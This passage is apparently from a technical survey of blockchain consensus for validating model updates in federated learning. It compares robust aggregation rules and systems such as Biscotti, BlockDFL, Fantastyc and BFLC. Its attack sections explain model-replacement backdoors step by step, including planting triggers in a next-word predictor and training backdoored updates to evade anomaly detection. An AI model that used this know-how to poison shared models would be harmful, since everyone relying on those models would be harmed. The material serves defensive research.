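# Blockchain consensus for validating model updates in collaborative learning

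## Collaborative learning, malicious participants and blockchain consensus

In collaborative learning, many parties train one machine-learning model without sharing their data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changed parameters, which are combined into a shared model, usually by a central server. Hospitals can build a diagnostic model this way without exchanging patient records, and a phone company can improve its keyboard without collecting what people type. But because nobody else sees how a party produced its parameters, a malicious participant can send ones that ruin the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it.

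Since 2018, researchers have proposed that participants test one another's contributions and then use a blockchain consensus protocol to agree on which ones enter the model. Consensus protocols keep cryptocurrency ledgers consistent across thousands of computers. The proposals combine two fields that developed separately, the statistics of averaging when some of the numbers are false and the theory of getting computers to agree when some of them are faulty or hostile.

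### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the most common form of collaborative learning its name, federated learning, and its standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg. The participants that train are the clients. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model, which is just a long list of parameters $w_t$, and sends it to a random selection of clients. Each selected client $k$ runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data: it takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to move the parameters to reduce the error on that batch, takes a small step, and repeats, usually for several passes over the data. It then returns its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. If client $k$ holds $s_k$ examples and the selected clients together hold $s$, the server computes

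$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{s_k}{s}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

and the next round begins. A client with 600 of the 1,000 examples in a round therefore has six tenths of the say. What a client sends, whether as new parameters or as their difference from $w_t$, is its update.

Phones upload slowly, so FedAvg makes several local passes in each round to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues found that it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method that sends one gradient per round.

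McMahan and colleagues also stressed that the data are non-IID, meaning that their distribution differs between clients. For example, one person may photograph dogs while another photographs receipts. An honest client with unusual data therefore sends an unusual update, which is a recurring issue for security. McMahan and colleagues left clients that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work, and they conceded that participants must still place some trust in the server.

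### How one client can overwrite the model

An average offers no protection against a client that lies. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server outputs any weighted sum of the updates, $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ with non-zero weights, a single client can force the output to be whatever vector $U$ it likes. The proof takes one line. The attacker sends

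$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

and everybody else's contribution cancels.

This attacker has to know what the others sent, which seems a lot to ask. But Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that it can get by without knowing, and called the result model replacement. They write the server's step as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(w^k - w_t)$$

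where $n$ is the number of clients in the whole system, $m$ the number selected this round, and $\eta$ a learning rate that the server sets. With $\eta = n/m$ this is the plain average. Suppose the attacker is client $m$ and wants the next global model to be $X$. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for the attacker's submission gives

$$w^m = \frac{n}{\eta}X - \Big(\frac{n}{\eta}-1\Big)w_t - \sum_{k=1}^{m-1}(w^k - w_t)$$

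The last sum is the part the attacker cannot see. Late in training, though, honest clients barely move the model, and their small deviations point in different directions and roughly cancel. Drop the sum and what remains is

$$w^m \approx w_t + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - w_t)$$

The attacker trains the model it wants, takes the difference from the current global model, and multiplies it by $n/\eta$. Suppose the global model is a plain average of ten clients' models, so the factor is 10, and the attacker wants to move one parameter from 2.0 to 2.3. The attacker sends 2.0 + 10 × 0.3 = 5.0. The nine others send about 2.0 each, so the average is about 23/10 = 2.3. An attacker who does not know $n$ and $\eta$ can raise the factor each round and observe how the global model changes.

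Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with 100 clients, trained on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, and on a next-word predictor for about 83,000 Reddit users. They used a scaling factor of 100 in both. After one malicious submission in one round, the global model's accuracy on the attacker's task jumped to almost 100%, while its accuracy on the ordinary task did not change. The effect then faded slowly. Attackers who tampered with their training data but did not scale their submissions failed completely in this single-shot setting.

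An update scaled up a hundredfold should be easy to spot by its size. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) considers norm clipping, in which the server shrinks any update longer than some limit $M$. An attacker can respond by keeping its update shorter than $M$ divided by the boosting factor during training, so that the boosted version still fits under the limit. This weakens the attack, but clipping alone does not stop it. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) regards one-off replacement as the less realistic threat and considers malicious clients that submit moderately poisoned updates over many rounds. The effect of a single attacker may fade as honest training continues, but the effect of several can build up without any one submission looking odd.

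### Ruining the model or planting a backdoor

*Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso et al., 2026) defines an untargeted attack as one that aims only to make the model worse at its main task. A crude method is to send random noise. A sign flip is more efficient. The attacker computes an honest update and reverses it, often magnifying it, so that the model moves away from the solution. In a label flip, the attacker trains correctly on wrongly labelled data, such as cats marked as dogs, so the harmful update comes from a real training run. Researchers often call malicious clients Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for participants that may behave arbitrarily, through malice or fault.

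A model with a backdoor works normally except on inputs that contain a trigger, where it does what the attacker chose. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made their image classifier label green cars as birds, and made their word predictor complete chosen sentences with chosen words. The attacker doesn't have to alter the photograph when the model is in use, because the green car itself is the trigger. Other backdoors rely on a small pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to the image.

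Backdoors are hard to detect by testing updates for accuracy on held-out data. Noise and sign flips lower accuracy, so the test can detect them, but a good backdoor hardly lowers it, and the attacker can train the model to keep accuracy high. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the attacker's model with the loss $\alpha L_{class} + (1-\alpha)L_{ano}$, where $L_{class}$ rewards accuracy on both the ordinary and the backdoor task, and $L_{ano}$ penalises whatever the defender's anomaly detector measures.

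*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) classifies attacks by what the attacker controls. Flipping labels before training starts requires only write access to the data. Changing the data in response to the current model also requires read access to the model. Sign flips and model replacement require running altered software in place of the training procedure. A client on its own machine can carry out any of these attacks.

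### Aggregation rules that limit outliers

Statistical defences replace the average with a rule that limits how far a minority of updates can shift the result. Below, $n$ is the number of updates in a round and $f$ is the number from malicious clients.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that combine the clients' values for each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the largest fraction $\beta$ and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the rest. The median stays within the range of the honest values if less than half of the clients are malicious, and so does every value left after trimming if at most a fraction $\beta$ of the clients are malicious.

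The geometric median treats each client's update $w_k$ as a point and returns the point $z$ that minimizes the weighted sum of distances to them, $\sum_k \alpha_k \lVert z - w_k \rVert$, where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of client $k$. Because the distances are not squared, a distant update has no more influence on the result than a near one of equal weight. The rule tolerates corrupted updates as long as they carry less than half the total weight.

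Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which returns one of the submitted updates unchanged. It scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest score. The score must leave out distant updates, because otherwise most of the attackers could send very distant vectors to shift the mean of all the updates, and one accomplice could submit a vector at the new mean and have it selected. Krum needs $n > 2f + 2$. The variant MultiKrum averages several of the best-scoring updates, so it discards fewer honest ones.

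A small example shows what these rules do. Five clients send updates to a model with two parameters, and client E is malicious.

| | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Client A | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Client B | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Client C | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Client D | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Client E (malicious) | −20 | 10 |
| Mean of the four honest clients | 1.025 | −0.5 |
| Mean of all five | −3.18 | 1.6 |
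| Median of all five | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Trimmed mean, one value cut at each end | 0.97 | −0.47 |
| Krum with $f = 1$ | 1.1 | −0.5 |

The mean now has the wrong sign in both parameters. The median hardly changes, and it would be the same if E sent −20,000. Krum scores each update using its $n-f-2 = 2$ nearest neighbours. D gets the lowest score of the five, 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, while E scores above 1,000.

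The honest clients in this table nearly agree, but with non-IID data their first parameters could easily be −3, −2, 4 and 5, which have a mean of 1. If E sends −20, the median of all five values is −2, and if E sends 20, it is 4. The median still lies within the honest range in both cases, but E can choose the direction of the step.

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this with a robustness coefficient, the worst possible ratio of the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest mean to the variance of the honest updates. With $n$ clients and $f$ attackers, no rule has a finite coefficient unless $n > 2f$, and even then the coefficient is at least $f/(n-2f)$. For ten clients, two of them attackers, that minimum is one third, while the paper's upper bounds are about 7.8 for Krum and 4.4 for MultiKrum when it averages eight updates.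 Some error therefore always remains, and it scales with how much honest clients differ.

Rules that compare updates only by distance become easier to attack as the number of parameters grows. Suppose honest updates differ from one another by about $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, so that the distance between them is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who copies an honest update and changes only one parameter can shift that parameter by $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ without standing out. In a model with a million parameters, that is a thousand times the normal spread. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) raised this problem and proposed Bulyan in response. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, Bulyan repeatedly applies a rule such as Krum to pick $n-2f$ updates, and then, for each parameter, averages the $n-4f$ picked values closest to their median. Bulyan requires a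 larger honest majority, $n \ge 4f+3$.

| Rule | Condition | Attackers tolerated among 20 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $n \ge 2f+1$ | 9 |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta = 0.2$ | $f \le \beta n$ | 4 |
| Geometric median, equal weights | $n \ge 2f+1$ | 9 |
| Krum | $n \ge 2f+3$ | 8 |
| Bulyan | $n \ge 4f+3$ | 4 |

The original guarantees of tolerance to malicious participants concern convergence, meaning that training still moves towards a low error. They do not rule out backdoors, and several assume that honest clients draw from the same distribution. Bagdasaryan and colleagues emphasised both limitations and reported that Krum strengthened their attack. This can happen because Krum selects a single update for the whole round, and an attacker can craft a backdoored update close enough to the others to be selected.

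Updates leak information about the data behind them, so some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but nothing about any one of them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also objected that median-type rules cannot work under such a protocol, a concern relevant to every scheme for inspecting updates. Pillutla and colleagues later found a way to approximate the geometric median with a few secure averages, which takes about three times as much communication. Their method requires even clients with corrupt updates to follow the aggregation protocol faithfully.

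### Blocks, work, stake and votes

Someone has to run all these rules. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server, but note that replication could remove this assumption. In replication, several machines perform the same steps and check one another, and a blockchain is one way to do this.

The data structure is simple. A hash function turns an input of any size into a short string of fixed length, always the same for the same input, and nobody can feasibly run it backwards. García-Márquez and colleagues write the hash of block $i$ as

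$$H_i = H(D_i, T_i, N_i, H_{i-1})$$

where $D_i$ is the data in the block, $T_i$ a timestamp, $N_i$ a number called the nonce, and $H_{i-1}$ the hash of the block before. If somebody alters the data in block 5, its hash changes and no longer matches the one inside block 6, and the mismatch runs through to the end of the chain. In federated learning the data can be updates, votes or global models. Since neural networks are large, many designs keep the model elsewhere and put only its hash on the chain.

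Hash links expose tampering, but a consensus protocol must determine who adds the next block. An open network cannot simply give each identity one vote, because one party could register many identities to gain influence, which is called a Sybil attack. *Bitcoin*, Nakamoto's 2008 design for the cryptocurrency, made influence depend on computation instead. Nodes called miners try one nonce after another until the hash of their block falls below a target value, and the first to succeed adds the block. This method, called proof of work, uses electricity to solve a puzzle whose answer has no other use. It resists Sybil attacks because a thousand identities on one computer can compute no more hashes than one identity can. When two versions of the chain compete, nodes follow the longer one, and honest miners stay ahead as long as they control most of the computing power.

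Proof of stake chooses who proposes or approves blocks according to the tokens they hold rather than the computation they perform. It is faster and much cheaper to run than proof of work. Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya (2025), in *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*, point out that it fits machine learning poorly because a participant with a large stake and poor data can dominate the outcome.

Nodes that know one another in advance can vote. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) introduced the classic voting protocol, PBFT, for replicated services such as file systems. One node, the primary, receives a request and proposes its place in the sequence (pre-prepare). The other nodes broadcast that they accept the proposal (prepare). A node that holds the proposal and $2f$ matching prepare messages from different nodes broadcasts a commit message. It carries out the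 request once it has $2f+1$ matching commits, including its own. If the primary stalls, the others replace it.

PBFT tolerates $f$ faulty nodes only if there are at least $3f+1$ nodes in total. With $n$ nodes, of which $f$ may be faulty, the protocol has to be able to proceed after $n-f$ replies, since the faulty nodes may never answer. But the $f$ nodes that haven't replied may be honest and slow, in which case all $f$ faulty nodes are among those that replied. That leaves $n-2f$ honest replies, which must outnumber the $f$ faulty ones, so $n-2f > f$, which gives $n > 3f$. With three nodes and one fault, a node may have to decide on two replies, one honest and one false, without being able to tell which is which. With four nodes, it has three replies, at least two of which are honest.

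The same arithmetic prevents two conflicting decisions. Among $3f+1$ nodes, any two groups of $2f+1$ share at least $f+1$ nodes. At least one of these is honest, and an honest node does not vote for two different proposals for the same position. Every node sends messages to every other, so the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes. Designs for federated learning therefore often limit voting to a small committee.

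### Agreement on a value and the quality of the value

Castro and Liskov state explicitly that their protocol does not stop an authorised user from writing garbage into a shared file. The protocol keeps every honest copy of the file system identical, so all of them will then contain the same garbage. Blanchard and colleagues made the corresponding point about machine learning before the blockchain proposals appeared. Processes can agree on how to change the parameters, but agreeing does not let them check that somebody computed the change correctly on real data.

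The one-third limit in PBFT applies to the nodes that vote, while the limits for Krum and the median apply to the clients that train, so a system can be well within one limit and far outside the other. Suppose four honest nodes run PBFT, and sixty of a hundred clients send sign-flipped updates. The nodes average the updates, agree unanimously on the result and record it in a block that nobody can alter. The consensus protocol has worked correctly, but the model is worse than before.

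Consensus prevents any single node from quietly dropping a client's update during aggregation, substituting a different average, or showing different global models to different clients. The quality of the agreed model depends on the test that honest nodes apply before they vote. They may use a statistical rule like the ones above, or a committee may measure accuracy on held-out data.

Accuracy testing is less suited to PBFT than statistical checks are. Castro and Liskov require that honest nodes given the same request in the same state always compute the same result. Nodes can meet that requirement when they compute a median over the same list of updates, but they will get different scores when each tests a model on its own private data. A design that uses accuracy testing therefore has to treat the scores as votes and have the nodes agree on the tally. If a backdoored update scores well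 with enough of the voters, the protocol will commit every honest node to it.

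## Biscotti and Fantastyc: committees that run a statistical filter

Committees that apply a statistical rule largely avoid the problem of conflicting scores, but a single server could apply the same rule. For each such system, it therefore helps to distinguish the protections the rule provides from those the ledger provides.

### How Biscotti produces a block

*Biscotti* (Shayan, Fung and colleagues, 2018) removes the server. The clients train the model among themselves, and each block on their chain holds the result of one round. A trusted authority distributes the first block, which contains the initial model and each client's public key and initial stake. Stake in Biscotti records past contributions. In the experiments, each client began with 10 units and earned 5 more whenever its update entered the model or it served on a committee.

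A round has five steps:

1. The clients work out who sits on the verification and aggregation committees. Imagine a ring divided into arcs, one for each client, with lengths proportional to stake. The hash of the last block points to a place on the ring, and the client that owns that arc gets the first seat. Hashing the hash gives the next place, and so on until the committees are full. Everybody arrives at the same answer, but nobody can predict it before the last block exists. A Sybil attack gains nothing, since extra identities only cut the same stake into shorter arcs.
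2. The remaining clients train on their own data. Each adds random noise to its update so that the validators cannot reconstruct its data. The noise comes from a few other clients, the noisers. The client finds them with a verifiable random function, a hash that depends on its secret key but that others can check.
3. Each validator on the verification committee collects $R$ noisy updates, runs Multi-Krum and signs the $R-f$ updates with the best scores. By default $R$ is 70 and $f$ is 33, so 37 updates pass. To enter the model, an update needs signatures from a majority of the committee.
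4. Each client with enough signatures splits its original, noise-free update into secret shares and distributes them among the aggregators. The aggregators add up the shares and reconstruct the total. Unless half of them collude, they learn no individual update.
5. An aggregator adds the total to the global model and publishes the new block.

Leaving the noise out of the total keeps the model accurate, but an attacker could hide a bad update if clients could choose their own noise. Suppose honest clients send about 1.0 for some parameter and an attacker wants to contribute −20. The attacker would pick noise of +21, the validators would see 1.0, and −20 would enter the model. Biscotti therefore makes every client commit in the first block to the noise it will supply in every round, before anyone can know the updates, and clients use one another's noise. A commitment is a short value that fixes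 a vector without revealing it. Multiplying the commitments to two vectors gives a commitment to their sum, so a validator can check that a noisy update is the committed update plus the committed noise.

The block records the hash of the previous block, the total of the accepted updates, the new global model, a commitment to each accepted update and the validators' signatures. Any client can multiply the commitments and compare the result with the commitment to the total. Clients reject the block if an aggregator has altered the total or included an update without enough signatures. These cryptographic checks ensure that the model contains exactly the updates that passed, but Multi-Krum alone determines which updates pass.

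### Biscotti under attack

Shayan and colleagues ran Biscotti on 20 cloud machines in six locations, with 100 clients by default. They trained two very small models, a 7,850-parameter classifier for the standard MNIST set of handwritten digits and a 25-parameter model that predicts credit-card defaults. In the main test, 30% of the clients flipped labels, marking 1s as 7s or defaults as non-defaults. Federated learning had trouble converging under this attack, while Biscotti reached about the same test error as federated learning without attackers.

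The federated learning baseline averaged every update it received, so the test compares Multi-Krum with no filter. A trusted server running Multi-Krum would presumably have rejected largely the same updates.

Committees also introduce a risk that a trusted server does not have. If attackers hold a share $s$ of the stake, the chance that they fill more than half of $k$ seats is at most

$$p = \sum_{i > k/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\, s^i (1-s)^{k-i}$$

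With $s = 0.3$ and the default of three validators, this comes to 21.6%, so in about one round in five the attackers could approve one another's poisoned updates. The classifier's error on 1s fluctuated at first and settled only as the honest clients' share of the stake rose from 70% to 87%. A committee of 26 brings $p$ just below 1%. When Shayan and colleagues repeated the attack with 26 validators and 200 clients, Biscotti needed no more rounds than federated learning without attackers.

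Multi-Krum also needs enough updates to compare, and higher poisoning rates required larger samples. With 30% poisoners, each validator needed updates from 70% of the clients, because a smaller sample could by chance contain a majority of poisoned updates. The filter also fails if the noise is too strong. The noise level depends on a privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, where smaller values mean more noise, and Multi-Krum was ineffective at values of 1 or below but worked at 2 or above. The filter therefore limits how thoroughly clients can hide their updates from the validators.

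Validators get the same result from Krum only if they run it on the same updates. In Biscotti they often don't, because each validator takes the first 70 updates to arrive, and network delays change which ones those are. With a larger committee, the number of updates that a majority accepted often fell below the 35 that a block needs, and the aggregators then waited for a 90-second timeout. When Shayan and colleagues measured how many updates Multi-Krum needs, they avoided this problem by having every validator wait for all the updates and then draw the same sample, using the hash of the last block as the random seed.

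Biscotti took 266.7 minutes to train the digit classifier for 100 rounds with 200 clients, while federated learning took 20.8 minutes. Both reached 92% accuracy, but Biscotti has no server whose failure would stop training. Shayan and colleagues tested this by shutting down random clients among 100 and replacing them with new ones. The credit-card model still converged when one client failed and another joined every 15 seconds. If a committee member disappears, the round times out and the next one begins. This resilience comes from the ledger, which gives newcomers the current model and stakes.

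The security tests cover only label flipping. Shayan and colleagues excluded backdoors and attackers who adapt to the filter, and they divided the data uniformly among clients. They acknowledge that Multi-Krum might reject an honest client if no other client has examples of a particular digit. Stake also does not protect against a client that behaves well until it gains influence and then attacks.

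### BlockDFL: accuracy tests first, then Krum

*BlockDFL* (Qin, Yan and colleagues, 2022) combines accuracy-based validation with a statistical rule. As in Biscotti, a client's stake determines its chance of a committee seat. By default, eight of the 50 clients aggregate in each round, seven validate, and the other 35 train.

Each aggregator works alone, sampling 15 of the updates it has received and favouring clients with more stake. It applies each update to the current model and measures the accuracy on part of its own training data. It then picks five of the updates above the median and averages them into a candidate for the next global update. The validators score the candidates with Krum and vote on them one at a time, using a simplified PBFT. A validator supports a candidate only if that candidate scores better than at least two thirds of the candidates. To win, a candidate needs the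 support of more than two thirds of the validators, or five out of seven. If no candidate wins, the block stays empty and the model does not change.

This arrangement lets the system use private test data without breaking PBFT. Aggregators can disagree about accuracy without causing a problem, because each one only proposes a candidate. The validators all run Krum on the same candidates, so honest ones get the same result. Qin and colleagues also argue that accuracy tests suit individual updates better than Krum does, since non-IID data can make honest updates very different from each other but still useful.

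Qin and colleagues tested BlockDFL on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both IID and non-IID data, with 0% to 60% of clients malicious. Malicious clients flipped labels, malicious aggregators averaged the updates with the lowest accuracy, and malicious validators reversed their votes. Without attackers and with IID data, BlockDFL reached 99.29% accuracy on MNIST and 87.41% on CIFAR-10, against 99.28% and 87.84% for ordinary federated learning. Its accuracy stayed fairly steady with up to 40% malicious clients. Under the same attack, Biscotti withstood 30% malicious clients on MNIST but less than 20% on CIFAR-10, so its original result may depend on how easy its tasks were.

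A tolerance of 40% is surprising for a system that uses PBFT, which tolerates less than a third. In *Secure and Efficient Decentralized Federated Learning with Data Representation Protection*, the first version of the paper, Qin, Deng and colleagues attribute it to stake. Suppose attackers hold 40% of the stake and each of the seven validator seats is drawn independently. Honest clients get at least five seats in 42% of rounds, and attackers do in 10%. In the remaining 48%, neither side has enough votes and the block stays empty. Only successful blocks earn stake, so on average the honest share grows and attackers get fewer seats as training continues.

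The model has less protection in the early rounds. With 30% or 40% malicious clients, the attackers' stake rose in some rounds, which Qin and colleagues take as a sign of successful attacks. They counted successful attacks only in the last 50 rounds.

The result also doesn't raise PBFT's limit on faulty validators. A committee of seven can tolerate at most two, but with 40% malicious stake it has three or more in 58% of rounds. The validators shared by two groups of five may then all be malicious, and they could help a malicious leader get two different blocks approved. The malicious validators in the experiments only reversed their votes, so the 40% figure applies only to that behaviour.

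BlockDFL's record helps keep poisoned updates out because accumulated stake influences both the sampling of updates and the choice of committees. A trusted server could keep the same kind of reputation score, but the ledger lets clients who do not trust one another rely on the same score.

### Fantastyc: servers that certify a median

Biscotti stores the whole model in every block, which limits it to small models. *Fantastyc* (Boitier, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2024) is designed to train models of several megabytes with thousands of clients. Because every blockchain node keeps its own copy of the chain and large transactions take longer to register, Fantastyc keeps updates and models in a separate replicated store and puts only their hashes on the chain. A small group of servers does the aggregation.

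Because a hash does not guarantee that a file is still available or was computed correctly, Fantastyc uses what Boitier and colleagues call a proof of availability and integrity. A server checks a file, stores it under its hash, and sends the other servers a signed copy of the hash. The proof consists of $f+1$ such signatures, where $f$ is the largest number of servers that may be malicious, so at least one signature comes from an honest server that has checked and stored the file. If the file is a client's update, the server checks only its format and whether the client was selected for this round. If it is a new global model, the server compares it with the one it has computed itself.

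Clients send their updates to all the servers, which build a proof for each update. As soon as a server has enough proofs, it submits them as a list to the blockchain in a single transaction. The first valid list on the chain becomes the input for the round. Every server fetches any updates it lacks and computes the coordinate-wise median.

Even with identical inputs, servers get slightly different results because of floating-point rounding. Boitier and colleagues saw differences reaching the third decimal place in models with 500,000 parameters. A server therefore signs any model within a set tolerance of its own. A malicious server could use this tolerance to shift the model slightly, but honest servers would not sign a larger shift.

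The servers need only an honest majority because the chain has already fixed the list of updates, so all honest servers compute nearly the same median. PBFT needs $3f+1$ nodes because it must choose safely between conflicting proposals while some nodes stay silent. Here $2f+1$ servers are enough, since the $f$ malicious servers cannot collect $f+1$ signatures for a false model and the $f+1$ honest servers can certify the right one without help. With three servers and one attacker, for example, the two honest servers can certify the model.

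The blockchain still needs more than two thirds of its nodes to be honest. In the experiments, each machine ran a server, a blockchain node and a storage replica, so an attacker who took over a machine would control all three. Boitier and colleagues therefore report that a system of 16 machines tolerates seven malicious servers if the blockchain nodes are counted separately, but only five malicious machines.

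The accuracy test used handwritten digits from 3,579 writers, with each writer's digits as one client's data. Fifty clients took part in each round, and the attackers reversed their updates and multiplied them by five. The table gives the accuracy after 500 rounds.

| Malicious clients among 50 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (FedAvg) | 98.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 96.7% | 96.3% | 94.7% | 10.0% |

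An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing among ten digits. The median lowers accuracy by about two percentage points when nobody attacks, and it fails once attackers are the majority. Boitier and colleagues ran these tests with a single server, so the median provides all the protection against malicious clients shown in the table.

Certification protects against malicious servers, but the time it adds grows with the number of servers. For a 12 MB model and 50 clients per round, Boitier and colleagues report that 500 rounds take 3.4 hours with one server, 5 hours with four and 13 hours with 16. Part of the increase came from the servers sending whole models to one another for comparison. The time to add a block did not depend on model size.

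Fantastyc's servers see individual updates, so clients disguise their data before training by blending each image with others and flipping the signs of random pixels. When clients blended four images, accuracy with median aggregation and no attackers fell from 96.7% to 92.0%. Biscotti's noise hides each update from the validators, though Boitier and colleagues doubt its purpose because Biscotti removes it before aggregation. Fantastyc has no specific defence against backdoors, which Boitier and colleagues leave to future work.

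### Ledgers that record updates without filtering them

Robust aggregation limits the effect of a malicious update but does not identify the client that sent it. *RollupFL* (Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) leaves aggregation to an ordinary server and uses the ledger only for evidence. It compares two kinds of record. In plain logging, the server stores each update with its hash, the time and the client's identity. In the blockchain audit, the client signs its update, and the ledger stores the signature and the hash. In both cases, an auditor examines the record after training.

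They trained a digit classifier on non-IID MNIST data for 20 rounds, with 20 of the 50 clients taking part in each round. Between 10% and 30% of the clients were malicious and either flipped the sign of their updates or tried to plant a backdoor by model replacement. The server combined updates using FedAvg, the median or Krum. Auditing barely changed accuracy under any of the three rules and did not make attacks less successful. The differences were in the time per round and two accountability scores, which the table gives for 30% malicious clients. The times are for FedAvg.

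| | No audit | Plain logging | Blockchain audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per round | 44 ms | 50 ms | 137 ms |
| Attacker attribution | – | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Tamper detection | – | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The accountability scores are hard to interpret. Chowdhury and colleagues define attribution as the fraction of malicious clients that an auditor can identify from the records. For plain logging, they suggest looking for reversed or unusually large updates. For the blockchain audit, they point to the signatures, but a signature proves only who sent an update. An auditor with a ledger would still have to look for suspicious updates, and the plain log already names each update's sender. Chowdhury and colleagues give no procedure that would explain the gap between 0.65 and 0.95, and they don't report a rate of false accusations.

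Tamper detection has a similar problem. They define it as the fraction of malicious updates that verification detects, yet a poisoned update with a valid signature and an unchanged hash passes every integrity check. They describe no experiment in which somebody altered the records. The comparison also introduces the ledger and signatures together, although clients could sign their updates in an ordinary log too. The scores are therefore weak evidence that a ledger helps to identify attackers. The design itself provides a better argument for the ledger, because a dishonest server can rewrite its own log but cannot secretly rewrite a record that many parties hold.

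Whether that is worth the added complexity depends on who distrusts whom. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) recommends using blockchain only for a concrete need, such as auditability or settling rewards, that simpler coordination and cryptography cannot meet.

*AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) describes a system for that kind of need, where anyone can join a training task for payment. A coordinator still aggregates the updates, but a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) handles the payments. A client locks a deposit to reserve a place in the round, trains, stores its update off-chain and publishes the update's hash. The coordinator then scores the updates and publishes the new model's hash, and the contract calculates refunds and rewards from the scores. A client forfeits its deposit if its update is missing or has the wrong format. A client that submits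 a sign-flipped update in the right format may earn no reward, but it gets its deposit back.

Balla and Lalis compared AuditFL with ordinary federated learning on MNIST, with up to 200 clients and 12 rounds. The two systems had the same accuracy at every number of clients, from 89.65% with one client to 89.21% with 200, because both combined the same updates in the same way. With 200 clients, AuditFL used 5,026 blockchain transactions. In tests with 50 clients, up to half dropped out, sent invalid files or failed to make their updates available. Every round still finished, and accuracy changed by a few tenths of a percentage point. None of these tests involved poisoned updates, and Balla and Lalis state that AuditFL is not a defence against poisoning.

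AuditFL improves security by making the coordinator's work auditable. The contract does not check the aggregation, but an auditor can fetch the updates, repeat the calculation and compare the hash of the result with the published one. The calculation must be reproducible to the last bit, because any difference produces a different hash. The rounding differences that Boitier and colleagues observed between honest servers would be enough to make an honest coordinator fail the check.

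## BFLC and BytoChain: committees that score accuracy

Krum and the median only compare updates with one another, so they cannot separate honest updates from malicious ones once there are as many attackers as honest clients. A node with its own labelled data can also check an update by running the updated model on that data and counting the mistakes. In BlockDFL, aggregators use such tests to prepare candidates for Krum. Other designs use measured accuracy to decide which updates to accept.

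### How BFLC scores updates and elects its committee

*A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed BFLC for a closed group of participants. The founding nodes act as managers. They are responsible for stopping Sybil attacks, since they check every device that wants to join and turn away any that the group has expelled for misconduct. Devices pay a fee for access to the model, and the managers distribute the money to clients according to the scores of their updates.

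The chain starts with a randomly initialised model in block 0. Clients download the latest model, train it on their own data and send their updates to a committee. Each committee member tests each update on its own data and reports the accuracy, and the median accuracy becomes the update's score. If the score is good enough, the committee puts the update in a block together with the score and the sender's address. Li, Chen and colleagues do not specify the threshold. Once the chain holds $k$ updates for the round, a smart contract triggers aggregation, and the next block contains the new global model. With $k = 99$, for example, blocks 0, 100 and 200 contain global models, and the blocks between them contain updates.

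Honest members with different data report different accuracies, but every honest node computes the same median from the reports, so the nodes can run PBFT on the result. (*Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (2021) has validators vote on each update instead.) The median also limits how far dishonest members can shift the score. Suppose five members test a useless update. Three honest members report 2%, 2% and 3%, and two accomplices of the sender report 95% and 97%, so the median is 3%. If a third accomplice replaced one of the honest members and also reported 95%, the median would be 95%.

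At the end of the round, the clients with the highest-scoring updates form the next committee. Committee members do not train, so they have no score and cannot serve twice in a row. Li, Chen and colleagues compare this rotation to cross-validation, in which each part of a dataset takes a turn as the test set. They also consider drawing the committee at random from the clients whose updates passed. This would bring in more varied data, but they think it gives weaker protection against attackers posing as honest clients.

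### BFLC's experiments

Li, Chen and colleagues tested BFLC on FEMNIST, a set of 805,263 images of handwritten digits and letters from 3,550 people. They simulated 900 devices with non-IID data in unequal amounts and trained AlexNet, an image classifier. Between 10% and 50% of the devices were active in each round, and 40% of the active ones formed the next committee.

Without attackers, BFLC's accuracy was 89.3% to 90.0%, depending on how many devices were active. Ordinary federated learning reached 90.0% to 90.4%, and a model trained on the whole dataset in one place reached 91.3%. Using a committee reduces the amount of testing. With 90 active devices, 36 of them on the committee, the members run 54 × 36 = 1,944 tests. Li, Chen and colleagues estimate that if every active device took part in validation, the number of tests would be the square of the number of devices, or 8,100 in this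 case.

The attack test of BFLC used 90 active devices, 18 of which had committee seats. Malicious clients added Gaussian noise to their updates, and malicious committee members scored these updates between 90% and 100%. BFLC withstood a much higher share of malicious clients than plain averaging or the coordinate-wise median.

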